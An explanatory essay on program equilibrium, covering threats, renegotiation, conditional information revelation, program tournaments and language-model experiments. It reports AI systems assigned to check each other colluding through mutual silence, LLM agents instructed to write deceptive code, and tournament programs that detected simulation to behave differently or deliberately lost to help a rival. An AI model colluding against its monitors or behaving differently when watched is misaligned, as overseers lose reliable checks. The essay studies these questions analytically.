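Ben can use the threat of vandalism to get more than he could by refusing to cooperate. His program could defect against any program that always cooperates, and vandalise against any other. Ann can give in by submitting a program that cooperates with programs that make this threat and defects against all others, or she can refuse by submitting DefectBot, which always defects.

| | Ben threatens | Ben submits DefectBot |
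|---|---|---|
| **Ann pays if threatened** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann never pays** | −4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben threatens and Ann pays, neither can gain by switching. The same is true if Ann never pays and Ben doesn't threaten. If Ben made the threat in person, Ann could hope he wouldn't follow through, since vandalism would only lower his payoff by 1 once she had refused. But his program can't reconsider, and this makes its threats credible as well as its promises to cooperate.

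Reading code makes refusals credible too. If Ben expects Ann's program never to pay, he would lose 1 by threatening her. The worst result comes when each expects the other to give in, so Ann commits to not paying and Ben commits to threatening.

### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy in 2021 called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the players' representatives interact so that every player ends up at least as well off as before, whatever the representatives would otherwise have done. The players don't have to agree on how likely a clash is or on who deserves what.

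Suppose two countries send representatives to settle a dispute, and the representatives might start a war. The countries could instruct them to fight a simulated war instead and treat losing it as seriously as losing a real one. The negotiations would then go as before, with the same concessions and the same winner, but nobody would die if they failed.

This requires the representatives to play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one, treating the simulated war as if it were real. A representative who knows that the war is harmless might bargain more aggressively. Each country also has to verify the other's instructions, because a country that sends a representative with a simulated army would do badly against a real army. Readable programs suit this well because their code can specify what they treat as a loss, and the other side can read it. But any unfairness in the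 original bargain remains, because the change affects only how much harm a failure does.

In a 2024 paper, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that renegotiate, chosen by players who assign probabilities to what others will submit. Each program first works out what the two would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs have a renegotiation procedure, they can move to an outcome that is better for both. Under fairly mild assumptions about players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can do this. One of these assumptions is that players don't expect others to punish them just for being willing to renegotiate.

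The programs still have to agree on which improvement to make, so the original conflict could return. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player can still count on doing at least as well as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for both players.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10, and each loses 5 if their demands are incompatible. In the efficient outcome that is worst for Ann, Ben takes all 10 and she gets 0. Renegotiation can therefore guarantee each of them 0 instead of −5. This guarantee won't tempt Ben to turn down an agreement, because every agreement pays him at least 0. It could still lead him to demand more, since he would no longer risk losing 5. The result doesn't settle whether players would respond this way, because it takes their beliefs about each other as given.

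DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this. In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee is worthless because a clash gives each of them 0 and some efficient outcomes give one of them no more than that. The guarantee is most useful in games where a clash is disastrous.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Players can also fail to agree because each knows something the other doesn't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, in general no way of bargaining can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, unless someone else subsidises them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies players whose devices can disclose such information only to devices that will use it acceptably.

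Players who can prove the truth may reveal it anyway. For example, the seller of an excellent car will show its service record, then so will the seller of a good one, and soon buyers assume the worst about anybody who shows nothing. But DiGiovanni and Clifton give examples in which being able to prove the truth isn't enough to make players reveal it.

Cooperation can fail when information is dangerous to reveal. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a dispute over land worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 2. Ben makes a single offer, and Ann either accepts it or goes to war. Ann has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case she would win a war four times out of five. Otherwise she is weak and would win one time in five. After subtracting its cost, war is worth an average of 6 to Ann if she is strong and 0 if she is weak.

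Ben could offer 6, which Ann would always accept, and keep 4. But he does better on average by offering almost nothing. If Ann is weak, she accepts and he gets about 10. If she is strong, she fights and he averages 0. He expects about 8, but a fifth of the time they fight a war that both could have avoided.

Suppose Ann is strong and would like to prove it, but the proof would reveal where her forces are and reduce her chance of winning to one half. War would then be worth only 3 to her, and Ben would offer her 3. She does better by withholding the proof and fighting, which gets her 6 on average.

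If programs can read each other, Ann can submit one that reveals how strong her forces are only to a program that will offer her 7 if she is strong. If Ben submits a program that makes this offer, a strong Ann gets 7 instead of 6, and he gets 3 instead of 0. Her program checks how his will use the information before revealing it, so his can't use it to make a lower offer.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices of this kind, which gives conditions under which players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also show how to write programs that come close to these equilibria, by extending the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates without doing so. The players must be able to prove what they reveal, and it is easier to prove where an army is than how much somebody wants a house. A folk theorem also shows only that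 good outcomes are possible, not that players will choose them. For example, Ann could have demanded 9 instead of 7, and Ben would still have done better to agree.

### Which equilibrium does a population reach?

Players may copy programs that have done well instead of reasoning about which equilibrium to choose. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with the eight programs and the payoffs from their tests of partial transparency, but let each program read all of its opponent's code.

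They began by finding every equilibrium in which players choose among these programs, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups.

| | Programs that players choose | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18, or 61% | 1.5 |
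| **Full defection** | DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0% | 0 |

EBot mostly cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot but not with DefectBot. The partly cooperative group contains only a single equilibrium.

DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each uses it with a probability of at least 1/9. In these equilibria, neither player can use CooperateBot with a probability above 2/3, because at 2/3 a DefectBot that exploits every CooperateBot it meets already averages 2, as much as the other programs.

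Duclaux and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting populations at random and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived.

The researchers repeated this with other sets of programs. A ten-program set added one program that cooperates with everything except CupodBot and another that cooperates with everything except DupocBot. In this set, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Against the program that targets DupocBot, DefectBot scores 3 and DupocBot scores 0, so that program can make DupocBot very rare before dying out itself. With two more programs, one of which cooperates much as DupocBot does but isn't a target, every population cooperated again. If the assumed answer to the unsolved question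 about the length of proofs is wrong, 95.9% of populations in the main set reach full cooperation.

These results are encouraging for populations stuck in mutual defection. Among constant defectors, tit for tat spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population. DupocBot loses nothing to DefectBot and earns 2 whenever it meets a copy of itself, so it can spread among DefectBots from any starting share. But it spreads very slowly when it is rare. In the equations behind these simulations, it would take about 50 units of time starting from a share of 1%, but about 500,000 starting from one in a million.

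The starting populations also favoured cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues made every mixture of the eight programs equally likely, so DefectBot had less than a 1% chance of starting with a majority. The chance of a population with more than 99% DefectBots was about one in 100 trillion, but readable programs would start from such a population if they appeared in a world where nearly everyone defects.

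The simulations are even less informative about who gets what. None of the eight programs demands an unequal share or makes threats, and every program plays against the same population, with no separate roles for Ann and Ben. So the unequal equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem could not have appeared, even if some players might have preferred them.

### Cooperation against somebody else

In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two prisoners cooperate by refusing to confess. If they are guilty, everyone else may be better off if they defect. Ann and Ben's shops also cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Kalai and colleagues point to price-matching promises that make the monopoly price each seller's best choice whatever the others do.

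Suppose mutual cooperation between Ann and Ben costs Carol 5. Ann and Ben gain 4 in total, so the three together lose 1. The proofs and simulations work as before, because Carol's payoff doesn't appear in either program.

Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion when agents coordinate for their own benefit and defeat the purpose of the arrangement they are part of. They are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another's work. If each system would gain by reporting the other's faults, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting, then mutual silence is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The people in charge may then want to limit what the systems can learn about each other, since full cooperation disappeared from the eight-program experiments when transparency was low enough.

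Outsiders can also pay players to defect. Competition authorities do something similar when they reduce or cancel the fine of the first company to report a cartel. Players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma don't need a reward to defect. But if Ann and Ben both submit DupocBot, a player who switches to DefectBot loses the 2 from mutual cooperation, so the reward for defecting would have to be more than 2.

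## What happened when programs were given each other's code?

Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs in their population simulations. Competitors who write their own programs may do worse, because they make mistakes, misjudge what others will submit and look for ways to cheat. LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed program equilibrium for years, held an open tournament in 2013.

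### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran a tournament between programs and published the outcome in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each of the 21 entrants submitted one program written in Scheme. Every program played one game against each of the other 20 and had ten seconds to read or run the other's code. If both programs cooperated, they scored 2 points each, and if both defected, they scored 1 each. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0. A program would therefore score 20 in total if everyone defected and 40 if everyone cooperated. The top scorer won half a bitcoin.

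The average score was 29.4, which implies that the programs cooperated in slightly less than half of their moves. Much of this cooperation did not depend on reading code. Three entrants submitted CooperateBots, which accounted for almost a third of the cooperation.

Margaret Sy won with 39 points. Her program ignored the other player's code and defected with 80% probability. It was lucky to cooperate in only one of its 20 games. The programs in second and third place just tossed a coin. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites these three as evidence that attempts to analyse code "failed so thoroughly" that ignoring the code worked better.

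Chance had a large effect on the official results. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. A forum member later reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

| | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 35.0 | Defected 80% of the time, at random |
| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.0 | Tossed a coin |
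| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.5 | Tossed a coin |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated the opponent, but defected in every official game |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated the opponent and tried to exploit it |
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.1 | Defected against everything except CooperateBots |

In the reruns, the two best programs both responded to their opponents but did well mainly by defecting. Another entrant found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with DefectBot. DefectBot would probably have scored about the same as selbram's program, so the reruns also don't show that reading code helped.

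### Why reading the code didn't help

Selbram submitted a MimicBot, a type of program that entrants had discussed before the deadline. A MimicBot simulates its opponent and copies its move, much like the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld published five years later. Selbram added a check to make it defect against programs that didn't properly simulate their opponents, and "expected a lot more MimicBot variants and mutual cooperations". But few others submitted one, and BloodyShrimp's included a trick for cheating other MimicBots.

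Quinn's program exploited a weakness in a popular test. Mennen's announcement had included an example program that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a CooperateBot. But a program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot may still defect against others. Quinn's program passes the test and then defects against the program that ran it. BloodyShrimp reported taking points from several entries that relied on similar tests.

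Random programs caused a different problem. If Ann's program runs a coin-tosser and sees it cooperate, the coin-tosser will still defect half the time in the real game. Running it several times would usually show that it was random, but few entrants had expected so many random programs. Some programs also had ordinary bugs. One, a variation on PrudentBot, crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code.

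### Longer games with simulation

A successor tournament in 2014 gave entrants a ready-made way to simulate their opponents but no longer let programs read their opponents' code. It also replaced the single game with matches of 100 rounds. Eleven programs entered. After all the programs had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again, and this continued until one program remained or the leaders tied. The organiser repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

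The programs CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied in 963 of the runs after cooperating with each other in every round of the final. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting near the end of its last match. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the remaining five, so they finished joint first overall.

The three leading programs all simulated later rounds to check whether their opponent would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and defected otherwise.

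Simulation can also solve the problem of a known last round. One entrant described a program that cooperates until somebody defects, but in round 98 simulates what its opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100. If the simulation shows a defection, the program defects from then on. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5. An opponent that planned to defect in round 100 would therefore lose at least 6 points over the last three rounds.

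But most of the cooperation in 2014 didn't depend on simulation. SimHatingTitForTat, which never simulated anything, had the second-highest average score in the opening stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well as his own program.

A later contest on the prediction market Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, limited programs to 240 characters. Programs could read and run each other's code, matches lasted from 1 to 100 rounds, and each program also played its own copy. The payoffs were the same as in 2013. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors and rule-breaking.

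The winning program, by an entrant called Multicore, simulated its opponent's current move and the next two moves the opponent would make if Multicore's program defected twice in a row. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the opponent was cooperative but would retaliate, so the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. The program presented itself to the simulated opponent as tit for tat, so the two programs didn't keep simulating each other.

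This program scored 85 points, slightly above the 84 that every program would have earned if all had cooperated. Tit for tat scored 66, DefectBot 57 and CooperateBot 42, the lowest score. When Multicore later averaged 100 repeats of the contest, the program still came first.

Some programs tried to detect when an opponent was simulating them, so they could behave differently in the real game. The organiser's simulation tool made this possible because it ran programs slightly differently from the tournament. Multicore avoided detection by writing a simulator that matched the tournament's conditions.

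Four submissions also cooperated with the winner because of its entry number, although Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such helpers. Three of these submissions lost on purpose. The person who wrote them explained that entrants could profit in the betting market by picking a strong program, improving its chances and then backing it.

Despite the longer matches, the average score implies that programs cooperated only about 42% of the time, compared with 47% in 2013.

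### Agents that learned while predicting each other

The tournament programs were fixed after submission. Adrian Hutter's 2020 paper, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents that keep adjusting their strategies. Two agents played the same game repeatedly. Each could predict how the other would respond to it. To stop them from predicting each other forever, Hutter required each to ignore its opponent with at least a small probability ε. Each agent also considered how changing its own strategy would affect the other's next adjustment.

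In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this combination reliably led to mutual cooperation. The agents had much more trouble reaching a good outcome in Chicken, where each tried to make the other give way and sometimes neither did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's paper as showing that transparent learning agents do not reach cooperative equilibria. This description fits the paper's results for Chicken but not for the prisoner's dilemma. Hutter attributes the difficulty in Chicken to having to choose between equilibria.

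### Language models as readers

Large language models can read and write code, so they could do the work that many of the entrants in 2013 failed at. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked several models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

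The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with random characters lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so the model wasn't just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Asking models to reason step by step made a large difference, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80%. Programs that used random numbers were harder to judge.

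This is far better than people do with strangers, whom they judge correctly about 60% of the time after a conversation. If Gauthier's constrained maximisers could identify both cooperators and defectors correctly 88% of the time, they would do better than cheats once they made up about 8% of the population.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked whether a program cooperates with a constant cooperator, which is the question Quinn's program exploited. A model could answer it correctly and still be cheated by the program. The test would also count PrudentBot as uncooperative because it exploits CooperateBot, even though it cooperates with its own copy. Nobody had written the library's programs to mislead a language model.

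### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then paired agents that both used Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent wrote a program that played a ten-round game and could read its opponent's code while it played. Afterwards, each agent saw its opponent's code and wrote a new program. The agents repeated this until each had written ten programs, and the researchers ran the whole process ten times for each pairing.

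Each agent had one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where that helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

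The programs used their opponent's code most in the first version and much less after that. The agents themselves, however, kept responding to what they had read. Another language model compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and judged that only about 10% of the new programs showed no reaction to it.

The programs' authors, rather than the programs themselves, were therefore reading the code, which changes the incentives. An author who responds in the next version is too late to prevent the first defection and can only deter it by threatening to lower the opponent's later payoffs, as in an ordinary repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

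The deceptive agents were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative type.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to calculate which type would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. These labels describe the agents' instructions. An agent told only to maximise its payoff may find that tit for tat is the best way to do so, so the success of payoff maximisers doesn't mean that defection took over.

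Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable populations approximate program equilibria. This is generous, because they compared only three types of agent in the calculation and didn't search for other programs that would do better. Both games also lasted several rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading code from that of repetition. Newer models have replaced all those that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested, and might read programs more accurately or write better deceptions.

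### Strategies in plain English

If a language model will interpret the code anyway, players could submit a description of their strategy instead. Glass tested this with a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In this version, the dictator reads the recipient's strategy and then either splits 60 equally or takes it all.

Each extra unit of money adds less to a player's payoff than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43, roughly five times as much. Every pair of strategies plays twice, with each as dictator once, so the two decisions together form a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

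The first tournament used nine short documents. For each decision, Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, received the rules and both documents and was told to apply the dictator's strategy and answer "share" or "take". Of the 81 decisions, which included those where a strategy met its own copy, 55 were to share.

The table shows how many times each strategy shared and received a share. The last two columns, calculated here from those counts, show each strategy's total gain compared with neither giving nor receiving anything.

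| Strategy | Shares with | Gave | Received | Gain with Glass's payoffs | Gain if b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 22.1 | 16 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators that aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 22.0 | 18 |
| **Chivalry** | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 20.7 | 16 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Those who return cooperation | 7 | 7 | 19.3 | 14 |
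| **Anti-exploiter** | Those who seem kind | 8 | 7 | 18.6 | 13 |
| **Universalizability** | Those whose copies would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 18.6 | 13 |
| **Intelligence** | Those whose choice depends on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 15.9 | 11 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 11.1 | 6 |
| **Selfish** | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |

All seven conditional strategies did better than the two unconditional ones. Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. This is much closer to a test of program equilibrium than the repeated games are, since no strategy could respond to a past move.

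Mirror's victory over Cooperation coalition is less secure. Mirror received one more share but gave five more, so it wins only if the benefit of a share is more than five times its cost, and Glass's ratio is 5.07. With Ann and Ben's payoffs and the same decisions, Cooperation coalition would have won comfortably.

Cooperation coalition did so well partly because Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence shared with it and got nothing back. These three strategies check what sort of strategy the recipient has, but not what it would do to them. Mirror does check this, and no strategy exploited it.

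When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule "share if they would share with me" is satisfied whether the two copies both share or both take. FairBot resolves this ambiguity with a proof. Claude simply decided that both would share. That is a sensible reading, but the document doesn't imply it, and a less charitable reader could have decided that both would take.

Some of Claude's other decisions are harder to explain. According to Glass, Cooperation coalition takes from strategies that subsidise defectors. Yet it took from Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, none of which shares with Selfish. The full documents may justify this, but Glass acknowledges that strict rules sometimes misfire against cooperative opponents. Such an error can be damaging, because losing a share is about five times as harmful as giving one.

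The tournament also leaves out the problem of verification, because Claude applied both players' documents, had no stake in the outcome, and always followed the displayed text.

### What separated success from failure?

Longer games were neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Hutter's agents and most of Glass's strategies cooperated in one-shot games. The programs on Manifold played up to 100 rounds, yet cooperated slightly less often than the 2013 programs.

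It mattered more whether a player could find out how the other would treat that player specifically. Hutter's agents could predict this directly, and Mirror's rule made Claude work it out. Many entrants in 2013 tested how an opponent treated some third program, so they learned little about their own game. Multicore's program is a partial exception. It showed its opponent a tit-for-tat player instead of itself, but it then played tit for tat against the opponents that passed, so the test closely matched the real match.

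A conditional cooperator also needs partners, so these results depend as much on which programs entered as on what reading code makes possible. Seven of Glass's nine strategies were conditional, so Selfish exploited only one opponent. In 2013, a defector could exploit three CooperateBots and several random programs, while selbram's MimicBot had no partner to cooperate with. MimicBot could have done very well in a field of mimics.

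Cooperation was also easier to find where nobody was trying to undermine it. Some programs in the open contests passed a test and then defected, behaved differently under simulation, or deliberately lost games to help a rival. Hutter's agents could manipulate each other's learning but couldn't misrepresent their strategies, and Claude applied Glass's documents as written. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents to deceive, and those agents gained little by it. But their opponents could read the deceptive code and rewrite their own programs before the next game. In a one-shot game, a program has to recognise the deception on first reading.
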